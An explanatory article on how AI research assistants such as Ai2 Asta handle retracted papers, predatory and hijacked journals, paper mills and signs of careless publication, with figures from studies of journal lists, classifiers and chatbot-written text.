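# How AI research assistants should weigh unreliable papers and predatory venues

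## What counts as an unreliable paper, and how does an AI research assistant use papers?

An AI research assistant uses a language model to search for papers, read them and write an answer or report with citations. Most use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds passages and the model writes its answer from them instead of from memory alone. Researchers, students and clinicians use these assistants to cover literature they have no time to read, so they often see only the assistant's summary of a paper. The literature the assistants search includes retracted papers, made-up papers, and papers in journals that sell publication without real review.

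One such assistant is Ai2 Scholar QA, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay tested it on a 2020 paper. A reader had found analytical errors in the paper, and the journal had retracted it in June 2021. Scholar QA cited and summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction. In an earlier test with a different retracted paper, from *Nature Communications*, it had described both the criticism and the retraction. Tay suspects the results differed because the *Nature Communications* paper was better known. Other articles had discussed that paper's faults, and the tool could draw on them. The 2020 paper's retraction had led to one post on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, one brief reader comment elsewhere, and no discussion in other journal articles.

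### Venue, fraud, retraction and error

The paper in Tay's second test was wrong and its journal had withdrawn it, but nothing in the story suggests fraud or a bad journal. Errors, withdrawal, fraud and bad journals are easy to confuse, but they need different treatment.

An AI research assistant can conclude little about a single paper from whether its journal is good or bad. Competent people publish in predatory journals, which take authors' fees and skip the promised checks. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey, 2019) cites a study of 46,000 researchers based in Italy, about 5% of whom had published in such journals, and adds that these journals have duped many of their authors. Web of Science and Scopus, the big citation databases, vet journals before listing them, but *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* (Jamaluddin, Goh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this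 vetting covers the journal as a whole and guarantees nothing about each article.

A paper is fraudulent if somebody invented its data, doctored its images or sold its authorship. Such a paper can stay in a respected journal for years, looking like any other publication, before anybody notices.

A retraction is a publisher's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, matched a database of retractions against peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and tallied the reasons publishers gave for 12,651 matches. The most common reason was errors or unreliable results (27%). Others included paper mills or rigged peer review (22%), reused or doctored images (17%), plagiarism (11%), publishing the same work twice (10%), and falsified or fabricated data (7%).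 One notice can give several reasons, and a cautious publisher may write "unreliable" where it suspects worse, so 7% is probably too low as an estimate of invented data. Still, the tally shows that a retracted paper isn't necessarily fraudulent. Its results aren't always false either, since a plagiarised result can be correct if the original was.

The retraction notice is also a separate document, and old copies of the paper do not change when it appears. *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation*, from the library of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre (MSK), gives an example from a test of the assistant SciSpace. The librarians looked up a breast cancer paper that had been retracted in May 2025, and SciSpace offered what appeared to be the original PDF, with no mark on it. When they asked its chat function about a retraction, it replied accurately but unhelpfully,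 "Sorry, this is not discussed in the paper."

The remaining kind of unreliable paper is honest but wrong because of a small sample, a mistake in the code or bad luck. It may come from careful researchers and appear in a good journal with no notice attached. Often only another study or an attentive reader reveals the error.

### What makes a journal predatory

Grudniewicz and colleagues begin with a patient they call Jane, who had exhausted the standard treatments for breast cancer. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions, and her son-in-law, one of Grudniewicz's co-authors, recognised the journal as predatory. The problem was that probably nobody had checked the article, though it wasn't known to be false.

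The same authors report the definition that most later work starts from. In April 2019, 43 participants from ten countries, among them publishers, funders, researchers, librarians and patients, met in Ottawa. They went through three rounds of a structured survey and twelve hours of discussion. Predatory journals and publishers, they agreed, are "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship", and four marks characterise them:

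- false or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor or a misrepresented editorial board;
- departures from best editorial and publishing practice, such as having no retraction policy;
- a lack of transparency, for instance about fees or contact details;
- aggressive and indiscriminate soliciting of manuscripts.

An "and/or" joins the marks, so a journal need not show all four.

The group's omissions matter more to somebody reading a paper. The definition does not mention the quality of peer review, although negligent review is the usual complaint against these journals. The participants judged it impossible to assess for now, because many legitimate journals keep their reviews secret too. They also left out intent to deceive, which outsiders can rarely establish. A poor but well-meaning journal may have a shabby website and, in its first year, no access to the bodies that vouch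 for good practice, so it can look much like a dishonest one. The definition therefore sorts publishers by conduct that outsiders can observe, and a reader cannot use it to find out whether anybody competent examined a particular paper before publication.

Many scholars prefer a spectrum to a yes-or-no label, partly for this reason. Šamárek and Martinek (2025), in *Unveiling the Predators*, argue that the boundary is fuzzy, that observers disagree about the criteria, and that a wrong label hurts the journal, its authors and its reviewers. Some journals appear on lists of both predatory and legitimate journals. Jamaluddin and colleagues note that a journal's ownership can change and its standards can slip after a database has admitted it. Šamárek and Martinek describe one alternative, a scheme by Teixeira da Silva and colleagues that borrows from credit ratings and puts each journal on one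 of ten levels, from AAA for the lowest risk to D for extreme risk.

A sharp line between predatory journals and others is useful in practice, because a funder has to decide whether to pay a fee and anyone counting predatory journals needs to know what to count. The Ottawa group compared the problem to aortic aneurysms, whose measured prevalence once varied fourfold depending on the definition used. A graded rating suits an AI research assistant better, since it can cite a paper with more or less confidence, but a rating with ten levels is no better than one with two if the evidence behind it is poor.

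### Hijacked journals, paper mills and other terms

A hijacked journal is a fraudulent copy of a real one, whereas a predatory journal publishes under its own name. Fraudsters copy the real journal's name, logo and ISSN (the number that identifies a periodical) on a new website, or take over its old web address, and then collect papers and fees. A botanist might pay to publish in what looks like an old society's journal and later find that the society has never heard of the article. Clumsy English used to expose these sites, but Jamaluddin and colleagues warn that generative AI now produces polished websites and convincing policy documents for them.

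A paper mill is a business that produces papers or sells authorship on them. A typical customer would be a doctor who needs a publication for promotion and buys second authorship on a finished manuscript. Mills do not depend on predatory journals. Šamárek and Martinek, citing a 2025 analysis by Richardson and colleagues, describe networks that broker authorship, coordinate submissions and target journals in recognised indexes. Checking only the venue will miss papers from such networks, which they report are growing faster than the measures against them.

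A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review. Plenty of sound research appears this way, but a reader cannot assume that anyone outside the research team has checked it. In early 2024, a team including the researcher Osmanovic Thunström deliberately exploited this lack of review. Smithsonian Magazine reported that they posted two preprints about "bixonimania", a disease they had invented, under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". Chatbots later described the disease as real. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three researchers in India also cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their article.

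Those references pointed to real documents about a made-up disease. A fabricated reference, by contrast, cites a work that doesn't exist, as when a chatbot supplies a plausible title, journal and year for an article nobody wrote. Citation padding is citing real works that the argument doesn't need, to look scholarly or to raise somebody's citation count. For example, a paper on irrigation might cite eight articles on face recognition, all by one author, for the remark that technology is advancing.

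Template residue is text left in a paper from a form, a journal template or a chatbot's reply, such as "insert affiliation here" under an author's name. Venue mismatch means that a paper's subject is outside the stated scope of the journal or conference, such as a study of chatbot honesty in a poultry science journal. Grudniewicz and colleagues consider it a clear warning sign when a journal solicits researchers whose expertise is outside its scope, and such a journal is likely to print mismatched papers. Either sign can also appear in decent work by a careless or badly advised author.

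### How Ai2 Asta turns a question into a report

Scholar QA, the tool in Tay's test, is now part of Asta, a set of research agents that Ai2 launched in August 2025. It is a good example because Singh, Chang and colleagues published its design and code in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), though Ai2 cautions in its launch announcement, *Asta* (2025), that the version in use may differ from the open-source one.

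An AI research assistant starts from an index of papers. Ai2's index holds more than 108 million abstracts and about 12.4 million full papers from its Semantic Scholar database, according to its *Getting Started Guide* (2026). The database's maintainers could account for source quality at this stage by leaving out retracted papers or attaching warnings to their records. Singh and colleagues describe records with year, venue and field of study, but mention no quality screen.

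**Query rewriting.** A language model rewrites the user's question as keywords for searching abstracts and as a paraphrase for searching passages of full text. It also extracts any restrictions the user gave on year, venue or field. This step filters for quality only if the user asks for it, for example by naming trusted journals.

**Keyword and passage search.** The search returns up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts. A passage runs to at most 480 tokens, or a few hundred words, and the system scores each one by a weighted sum:

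$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{embedding similarity} + 0.4 \times \text{BM25}$$

Embedding similarity turns the question and the passage into lists of numbers and measures how close they are in meaning. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a passage higher when it shares words with the question, especially rare ones. Neither measure accounts for who published the paper or whether it has since been retracted or refuted.

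Something like reputation may influence an assistant through the abstracts it retrieves. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, note that Semantic Scholar favours close title matches and highly cited recent papers. But citations measure attention. A study of ChatGPT in education gathered 504 citations between its publication in May 2025 and its retraction in April 2026, according to flyingpenguin's *Integrity Breach*, a commentator's blog post. A ranking that favours recent, highly cited papers would have raised its position.

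**Ranking by relevance.** A second model, called a cross-encoder, processes the question and each passage together to score the passage's relevance, and the system keeps the 50 best passages. Singh and colleagues chose this model from eight candidates by testing them on 225,618 passages that GPT-4o, a language model, had graded from 0 to 3 for relevance. The grades covered only relevance, so the selection did not penalize a fabricated trial on the right topic. Developers could also grade passages for soundness and use both grades to choose a ranker.

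A language model then reads the surviving passages paper by paper, along with each paper's abstract, and copies out the sentences that help answer the question. If it finds nothing relevant, it drops the paper. It could also drop a paper for template residue or an impossible method, but irrelevance is the only reason given in the published description. Because the model handles each paper separately, it cannot notice at this step that one contradicts all the others.

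**Writing with citations.** The model drafts an outline, assigns the quotes to its sections and writes them in order, citing a source for each claim. It could weigh strong evidence against weak at this stage, but Singh and colleagues describe no instruction to do so. They say that when a quote cites another paper, the model may receive that paper's abstract and cite it too, although the paper never passed through the search or the ranking. This is meant to reach foundational work, but the same route could lead from the *Cureus* article to the bixonimania preprints. In half of the queries in Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa's study, Asta cited more papers than its search had marked as relevant, which this route may partly explain. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa suspect further, undisclosed selection, and found that the references changed when they repeated a question.

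The writing model's memory is a poor safeguard against citing retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, and each model denied the retraction in more than 80% of cases. Consistent with this, Gracia's check of peS2o found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the collection for 79% of a sample of its retracted papers. Newer models may identify more retractions from memory, but not those that came after their training.

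So the assistant has to retrieve the warning along with the text. If Tay's explanation is right, Scholar QA flagged the *Nature Communications* paper because its search had turned up articles that discussed the paper's faults. A rival assistant, Undermind, caught the quiet retraction that Scholar QA missed, and Tay's explanation was that Undermind's record of the paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

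Users can ask for changes to a finished report, and Ai2's guide suggests "Filter for peer-reviewed studies only". This is the most explicit quality control in the published material, but it depends on the user thinking to ask for it. The filter should remove the bixonimania preprints, but the *Cureus* article that accepted their claims would have passed. Asta's records are also incomplete. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found no source information for 23 of 262 references in their first round of queries and 19 of 273 in their second. One early user of Scholar QA complained that the articles it chose were "not from top journals", but a preference for top journals would not have kept out the retracted paper from *Nature Communications*.

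## Can a tool tell a predatory venue from a legitimate one?

To recognise predatory journals, an assistant can check each one against a list, run a classifier trained on journals' websites and publication records, or ask a language model. All three methods assess the journal rather than the individual paper.

### Lists of predatory and legitimate journals

The best-known list was the work of one person, Jeffrey Beall, a librarian at the University of Colorado Denver who coined the term "predatory" for such journals. He kept the list on a blog, which went offline in January 2017, but copies remain online. *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) reports that the unidentified keeper of one copy promises only to update links and add notes, so that copy mostly reflects the journals of 2017. The company Cabells sells access to a newer database, Predatory Reports, which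 listed more than 20,000 journals by January 2026.

The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) instead lists journals that meet its standards. More than 100 volunteers from nearly 50 countries review journals for it by hand, as Lius reports in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*. DOAJ also keeps a public log of the journals it has withdrawn. *Predatory journals and meetings in forensic sciences* records Beall's complaint that DOAJ relies on data from the publishers.

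Some governments keep lists too, partly because they reward researchers for publications. Algeria's research directorate names predatory journals and publishers, and India's University Grants Commission has published lists of cloned journals and of journals it has removed. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* (Eykens, Guns and colleagues, 2019) describes five annual screenings of the articles that universities in Flanders submit to the regional funding system.

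These lists sometimes contradict each other. Šamárek and Martinek show a comparison of Beall's list, DOAJ and Cabells' two lists, one of predatory journals and one of legitimate ones, in which 72 journals have conflicting labels. The lists also lag behind the publishers. Daniel Acuña, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), compares keeping up with them to whack-a-mole, because a company whose journal ends up on a list often opens a new website under a new name.

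### How often do researchers cite listed venues?

Florath measured how often papers posted to arXiv in 2025 cite such venues. arXiv is a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, mainly, post preprints, many of them with source files. The study covers the 167,727 submissions with a usable reference file in the BibTeX format, 59% of the year's total. The files held 113 million entries because some authors attach an entire downloaded database and cite only a few entries from it. Florath kept the 8.7 million entries that the submissions cite.

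To assess the venues, Florath used Aletheia-Probe, an open-source tool that Florath also developed. It draws on 22 sources:

- nine lists of predatory journals, publishers or conferences, including Beall's and the Algerian one;
- eight indexes that count in a venue's favour, such as DOAJ and Scopus;
- three automatic analyses of a venue's publication and citation patterns, which can count either way;
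- two sources, on hijacked journals and on retractions, that the tool reports separately and leaves out of the verdict.

Each source that recognises a venue contributes a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The strict verdict is "predatory" if the venue appears on at least one of the nine lists and the evidence against it outweighs the evidence for it:

$$\sum_{\text{against}} c_i > \sum_{\text{for}} c_j$$

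About a quarter of the 8.7 million entries were preprints, books and other items that the tool does not assess. Another 26% had venue names that it could not confidently match. Of the remaining 4.28 million references, 2,197 received the strict verdict. This is about one in 1,950 (0.051%), or 0.025% of all 8.7 million entries. Florath also counts every reference whose venue is on at least one predatory list, whatever the other sources indicate. There are 5,911 of these, or 0.068% of all entries.

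The average submission cites about 52 works, so a small rate per reference becomes a larger rate per submission. Of the submissions with at least one cited entry, 1,917 (1.15%) cite at least one venue with the strict verdict. An assistant that followed the references of a few hundred recent arXiv papers would probably encounter some of these venues. The rate was highest in computer science, at 1.42% of submissions, and lowest in mathematics, at 0.38%. Medicine, where a bad reference can hurt a patient, is hardly represented on arXiv.

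Florath calls the figures operational estimates, and they may be too low. If 1% of the unmatched references pointed to predatory venues, the strict count would be eleven times as high. One percent may be too high an assumption, since ten names account for 37% of the unmatched references, and the most frequent names include abbreviations of famous venues, such as MNRAS and NeurIPS. Nobody has checked the thousands of rarer names.

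A more serious problem is that the tool's "legitimate" label mostly means that some index includes the venue. Of the journals that DOAJ has withdrawn for falling short of its standards and that appear on none of the nine predatory lists, the tool still labelled 67% legitimate. When Florath also counted these withdrawals as evidence against a venue, the strict count rose from 2,197 to 6,056. The new count is probably too high, because DOAJ withdraws journals for lesser faults than predation and has since reinstated 16% of those that Florath could check.

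The rule for combining the evidence matters even more. Florath tried counting a reference as predatory if at least two of the sources indicated it was, which sounds stricter than the tool's own rule. That rule flagged 13,396 references, more than twice as many as match any predatory list, so most of them must have been flagged by the automatic analyses alone.

### How far do the lists agree?

Florath also tested each list against the other evidence. For every reference that matched a list, Florath recalculated the verdict without that list's contribution. The table also gives the share of matches for which at least one other source pointed towards "predatory", even if it was too weak to determine the verdict.

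| Predatory list | Still predatory without the list | Some other source agrees | Cited references matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSCIEN, publishers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 102 |
| predatoryjournals.org | 94.2% | 96.7% | 121 |
| Beall's list | 63.6% | 99.3% | 2,320 |
| KSCIEN, single journals | 61.9% | 99.6% | 2,202 |
| Algeria, national list | 19.8% | 37.6% | 4,125 |
| India, cloned journals (Group II) | 2.2% | 94.3% | 229 |
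| KSCIEN, conferences | 0.0% | 94.3% | 53 |
| India, delisted journals (Group II) | 0.0% | 60.0% | 30 |
| India, cloned journals (Group I) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 7 |

The organisation KSCIEN keeps separate lists of predatory publishers, journals and conferences. The Indian lists follow the two groups that the University Grants Commission sorted its journals into.

This kind of agreement isn't proof. Two lists may agree because their keepers relied on the same source, and a list may differ from the others because its keepers noticed something first. The three lists at 0% are also tiny. Still, an assistant's warnings would vary greatly depending on which list its developer picked. The Algerian list alone accounts for 70% of the broader count, and the other evidence doesn't support four out of five of its matches.

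Combining the sources makes the result only slightly steadier. Leaving out the Algerian list lowers the strict count by 16.5%, to 1,834, and leaving out Scopus raises it by 22%, to 2,680. That range may be tolerable in a study of the whole literature, but for a single journal, the choice of sources can decide whether an assistant recommends it or warns against it.

### A match with the wrong journal

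Even with a correct list, a tool can give a false warning if it confuses two journals with the same name. The ISSN is meant to prevent this, but half of the references that were initially judged predatory did not include an ISSN.

Aletheia-Probe keeps its records by venue name. When a reference with an ISSN matches a record that has none, the tool adds the ISSN to that record. Later references with the same ISSN then match the record too, even if it came from a list entry for a different journal with the same name.

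Florath looked for such mix-ups by comparing the ISSN in each reference with the ISSN on the record behind its verdict. Of the 2,723 references that the tool had first labelled predatory, 534 (19.6%) failed this check. Only 1,357 of the 2,723 had an ISSN to compare, so the failure rate among those was 39%. In 488 of the 534 failures, Florath inferred the mix-up because the record had no ISSN and the reference's ISSN appeared on a separate record of the same name.

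Removing the misdirected evidence reduced the count from 2,723 to the 2,197 given above. Even so, Florath could verify the venue's identity for only 33 of those. The others may be correct, but 62% of them have no ISSN to check.

Searching a list by journal name can wrongly implicate a legitimate journal. Springer Nature publishes the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, and the Algerian list has an entry with that title, but the web address in the entry leads to a different site. An archived copy from February 2024 shows a journal with the same title and a different ISSN, which Florath could not find in two large publication databases. Florath concludes that the site was a clone impersonating the real journal. The Algerian officials had apparently listed the clone, but anyone who searches their list for the real journal by name will find that entry.

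The arXiv submissions cited the journal 1,719 times, and Florath used the ISSN or the DOI (an article's permanent identifier) to trace every citation to the Springer journal. The strict verdict was correct because at least seven other sources recognised the journal as legitimate, which outweighed the list. The broader count doesn't weigh such sources against the list, so it includes these 1,719 references, which make up 29% of its total. They also made mathematics look like the worst field, with 5.6% of its submissions citing a listed venue, compared with 2.8% overall.

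Florath suggests that authors could run such a tool on their bibliographies before submitting, and compare ISSNs by hand whenever it reports a match. An assistant could make the same comparison automatically. Florath has not released the verdicts on individual papers or any list of venues, because errors like these could harm authors.

### Classifiers trained on websites and publication records

A classifier can assess a journal that nobody has listed yet. Chen, Su and colleagues (2023), in *An open automation system for predatory journal detection*, built one from the words on journals' websites. They collected text from 833 sites on lists of predatory journals and 1,213 on lists of legitimate ones, and looked for words that were much more common in one group than the other. The candidates included "international", "American" and "global". In their own tests, the best of eight algorithms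 found 98% of the predatory journals.

The tool did badly on journals with established reputations. Šamárek and Martinek report that Teixeira da Silva and colleagues ran it on the Financial Times 50, a list of prestigious business and management journals. It marked 88% of them as suspected predatory and six as normal. In a later test, described in *An artificial intelligence tool misclassifies sport science journals as predatory* (Teixeira da Silva and Scelles, 2024), it marked 47 of 124 ranked sport science journals as suspected predatory.

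Chen and colleagues tested their system on journals from the same lists that supplied its training examples, and the results did not hold for other journals. Many of their legitimate examples came from DOAJ, so the training data probably included few websites of subscription journals. Many respected journals also have "American" or "international" in their titles.

*Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals* (Zhuang, Liang and Acuna, 2025) drew on more kinds of evidence. Acuna, the computer scientist quoted earlier, described them to Beadle in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals*. The classifier checks a journal's website, including whether the site names an editorial board whose members appear in databases of researchers. It also examines the site's code, because some companies reuse code when they start a new journal, and it analyses publication records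 for patterns such as frequent self-citation.

Publication records alone worked nearly as well as the full set of features, which Acuna's team had not expected. This helps because many websites block automated visits, and a polished website is little proof that a journal is legitimate. Questionable journals published unusually many articles, and their authors had more affiliations and cited themselves more. Jennifer Byrne, a research-integrity investigator who was not involved in the study, told Lius that a classifier with so many features might be harder for dishonest journals to game. She worries more about problematic journals that look fine and belong to reputable publishers.

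According to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*, the classifier was trained on 12,869 journals that DOAJ listed and 2,536 that it had removed for questionable practices. The classifier therefore reflects DOAJ's standards and any mistakes its volunteers made. Acuna chose the label "questionable" because it is milder than "predatory".

The researchers then applied the classifier to 15,191 open-access journals from Unpaywall, a directory of free research articles. Physics World reports that it flagged 1,437, of which 1,092 were questionable and 345 were not, and that it missed around 1,780 others. The remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction:

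| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable | 1,092 | about 1,780 | about 2,870 |
| Legitimate | 345 | about 11,970 | about 12,320 |
| Total | 1,437 | 13,754 | 15,191 |

Three rates describe its performance. Precision is the share of flagged journals that are truly questionable, and recall is the share of questionable journals that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate journals that it flags by mistake:

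$$\text{precision} = \frac{1{,}092}{1{,}437} \approx 76\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1{,}092}{1{,}092 + 1{,}780} \approx 38\%$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{345}{12{,}320} \approx 2.8\%$$

So the classifier misses more than three out of five questionable journals, and a journal without a flag is not thereby in the clear.

The "false positive rate of around 24%" that people often quote for this classifier is the share of its flags that are wrong, or 100% minus the precision. Acuna used the phrase in the interview with Beadle, and Florath repeats it. Acuna went on to explain that of around 1,400 flagged journals, just over 300 would turn out to be fine. Somebody who took the 24% for the share of legitimate journals flagged would expect almost 3,000 false alarms from this screening instead of 345.

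These counts are partly estimates, since human experts reviewed only some of the flagged journals, according to the University of Colorado Boulder. Lius reports that the accuracy figure of about 75% came from repeatedly training the classifier on part of the DOAJ data and testing it on the rest. Only about 2,000 of the Unpaywall journals are in DOAJ, so the classifier may do worse on the others, as Chen and colleagues' classifier did on unfamiliar journals.

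The classifier gives each journal a probability of being questionable, and users can also adjust the cut-off for flagging a journal. A lower cut-off catches more bad journals but raises more false alarms. Acuna compares a very low cut-off to airport security, where staff stop many ordinary passengers to avoid missing a dangerous one.

### Why most flags on references would be wrong

A classifier that is right in three out of four flags would be useful to a librarian, but it would do far worse if an assistant applied it to references, because the base rate (the share of items that really are questionable) is much lower there. About 19% of the journals in the Unpaywall screening were questionable, compared with 0.051% of the arXiv references Florath could classify that had a strict predatory verdict.

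Take a million references at that base rate. About 510 cite predatory venues, and with a recall of 38% the classifier flags 194 of them. The other 999,490 references are legitimate, and with a false-positive rate of 2.8% it flags about 27,990 of those. The share of flags that are right is then

$$\frac{194}{194 + 27{,}990} \approx 0.7\%$$

An assistant that deleted every flagged reference would discard about 144 sound ones for each predatory one it caught. The classifier's error rates are the same as before, but it now has far more legitimate items to misclassify. The same thing happens when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease.

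The calculation assumes that a citation of a famous journal is as likely to be falsely flagged as a citation of an obscure one. In Florath's data, however, half of all references to legitimate venues go to just 110 of 33,654 venues. If the classifier judged those 110 correctly and kept its usual error rate on the rest, the share of flags that are correct would double to about 1.4%. If the false-positive rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.028% of legitimate references, about 41% of flags would be correct. The concentration of citations can also make results worse, because a false flag on one heavily cited journal produces thousands of false warnings, much as the Algerian entry produced 1,719.

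The base rate is also uncertain, but a higher one changes little. Using the 6,056 references that Florath counted after adding DOAJ's withdrawals, the base rate would be about 0.14%, and about 2% of the flags would be correct. The example also treats "questionable" and "predatory" as equivalent and applies an open-access classifier to journals of every kind, so the 0.7% is only a rough guide.

An assistant should treat a classifier's flag as a reason to look closer. It could also run the classifier only on venues that no established index lists. Predatory journals are presumably much more common among these venues than among references in general, so a flag would be more likely to be correct.

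Predatory references are rare, which also makes it hard to find out how many a tool misses. If one in 1,950 of the references that a tool passed were predatory, a reviewer would have to check about 5,880 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Florath decided against such a review. It might not have settled much, since people can also disagree about journals. Florath cites a 2021 study by Ng and Haynes of four checklists that are used to spot predatory journals and that others had rated as evidence-based. Nobody had tested whether two people using the same checklist would reach the same answer.

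### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot is the easiest option, since the user only has to type the journal's name, but early results were poor. *Diagnosis Unreliability of ChatGPT for Journal Evaluation* (Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues, 2024) found ChatGPT unreliable for evaluating both predatory and hijacked journals.

*Benchmarking AI chatbots* (Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen, Perplexity and Claude on hijacked medical journals. It used 21 known hijacked journals and 10 newly detected ones, along with the real journal in each case. Some questions asked for general information about hijacked journals, while others asked the chatbot to identify the fraudulent websites or verify the genuine ones.

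The chatbots could provide general information about this kind of fraud, but they could not reliably tell real journals from copies. Copilot did best but still made mistakes. Hegedűs and colleagues warn that a chatbot may accidentally promote a hijacked journal, for instance by recommending the copy to an author who asks where to submit.

Newer models have since replaced those seven, and one that can open both websites and compare them may do better. The task is harder for a model that has only the reference. Florath examined 455 cases in the Hijacked Journal Checker, a list that Retraction Watch publishes, and in 370 of them the copy used the real journal's ISSN. The journal title and ISSN then look correct in a reference to an article that the real journal never published. To catch this, an assistant has to look for the article itself, for example in the real publisher's archive.

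## What signs of unreliability does the paper itself carry?

Besides considering the venue, an assistant that has retrieved a paper can check its text, author list and publication record for signs of careless or fraudulent production. Most of these signs show how the paper was produced and are only indirect evidence of whether its results are true.

### Leftover chatbot phrases

A 2024 article on lithium batteries opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The authors had apparently pasted in a chatbot's entire reply, and neither the reviewers nor the editors deleted the first sentence. The journal later retracted the article.

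In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) analysed the first 500 suspected cases in Academ-AI, a public collection that Glynn maintains. Glynn searched Google Scholar for typical chatbot phrases, read every hit and discarded those where the context showed an innocent use. In 55% of the cases, the text contained "I" or "my" referring to the chatbot. In 49% it mentioned the date of the chatbot's last update, and in 32% it included "Certainly, here" or a similar phrase.

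Respected publishers let these phrases through too. Major publishers produced 13% of the 449 journal articles in the collection and 88% of the 51 conference papers, most of which came from the engineering association IEEE. Glynn also found that the indexed journals in the collection had higher citation rates than other indexed journals. Size may explain part of this, because the journals in the collection published a median of 363 documents in 2023, compared with 42 for the others, and so had about nine times as many chances to print a leftover phrase.

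Some of the phrases also show that a paper's publication date is false. About 7% of the 500 papers were dated before 2022, although ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Glynn kept them because no reputable index confirmed the dates.

A leftover chatbot phrase is strong evidence of careless checking, since the authors, reviewers and editors all had a chance to notice it. When such a phrase has an innocent explanation, it is mainly that the paper is about chatbots. The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a publishing blog, searched for three stock phrases and found 19 articles, 15 of them about ChatGPT or AI. An assistant therefore has to read the surrounding sentences before objecting.

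The other four articles came from a period in which researchers published nearly 5.7 million. Because the phrases are so rare, their absence is hardly informative. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of carelessly checked papers contain one, but only 0.001% of carefully checked papers do. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is in one case than in the other, would be

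$$\frac{0.01}{0.00001} = 1{,}000 \ \text{ for a phrase}, \qquad \frac{0.99}{0.99999} \approx 0.99 \ \text{ for no phrase.}$$

Finding a phrase multiplies the odds of careless checking by 1,000, while finding none barely changes them. A publisher may also have deleted the phrase from the online version without a notice. In *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity*, Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues (2026) describe such changes as extremely difficult to track down.

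Even a glaring chatbot phrase doesn't prove that a paper's results are false. The battery researchers may have run every experiment properly and asked the chatbot for help only with the introduction. A phrase in the results section is more worrying because the chatbot may also have supplied the findings.

### Why chatbot editing is not evidence of a false result

Most biomedical researchers now get some help from a chatbot with their writing. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated how many in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, using 1.19 million open-access papers. They started from 379 words that had become suspiciously common since ChatGPT's release, such as "delves", "potential" and even "these". From the trend in 2018–2022, they calculated the share of papers $h$ that would contain a given word if chatbots did not exist, and compared it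 with the observed share $q$. Even if every chatbot-assisted paper contained the word, the share of assisted papers $\beta$ would have to be at least

$$\beta \ge \frac{q - h}{1 - h}.$$

For "these" in abstracts from December 2025, $q$ was 0.50 and $h$ was 0.33, so chatbots had helped with at least 25% of the abstracts. Sets of several words gave higher and more accurate estimates. For full papers from that month, the estimate was 89%. Signs of chatbot use were most common in the discussion, where they appeared in 68% of 255-word passages, and least common in the methods, at 32%. The figures may be somewhat too high if people have picked up the chatbots' vocabulary.

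When a chatbot has helped with 89% of papers, its help cannot be much of a warning sign. If 10% of all papers had false results and a chatbot had helped with every one of those, only 11.2% (0.10 / 0.89) of the assisted papers would have false results, compared with 10% of all papers.

An assistant that marked down chatbot prose would also mark down people who write in a second language. In 2025 the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest. The method behind the estimate can't identify individual papers, because it compares word frequencies across thousands of them. Detectors designed to judge a single text have limited accuracy and may be biased, and *Disclosure is not documentation* repeats the advice that editors should never rely on them alone in misconduct cases.

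Authors' own declarations of AI use are no better as a guide. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) describes a search of 164,000 full texts for such declarations. Only 0.1% of papers include one, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed*, although nearly all of the 5,114 journals surveyed allow AI for writing and editing. A chatbot can introduce mistakes, such as fabricated references, so an assistant has to check for those directly.

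### Tortured phrases

Before chatbots, people who wanted to disguise copied text often ran it through paraphrasing software, which replaced words, including technical terms, with synonyms. "Signal to noise" became "flag to clamor", and a convolutional neural network became a "convolutional brain organization". *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave these substitutions their name and reported them mainly in computer science papers.

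Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, also built the Problematic Paper Screener, which searches about 130 million publications every week. Cabanac and Cyril Labbé write in *Problematic Paper Screener* that it has contributed to more than 1,000 retractions. The screener's tortured-phrase detector uses a list of known expressions, which had grown to more than 7,000 by the time of Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues' *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*. Some entries match only if their words appear close together, for example within five words of each other, and others only if the correct term also appears in the paper. People then assess the flagged papers.

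One odd phrase could be a clumsy translation, but several are hard to explain innocently. CNRS News, from France's national research centre, reports that when people reassessed papers with two or more listed phrases, at least 98% turned out to be plagiarism. Users of the Problematic Paper Screener can look up published papers by DOI, though they cannot upload a manuscript, according to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An assistant could look up every paper it plans to cite.

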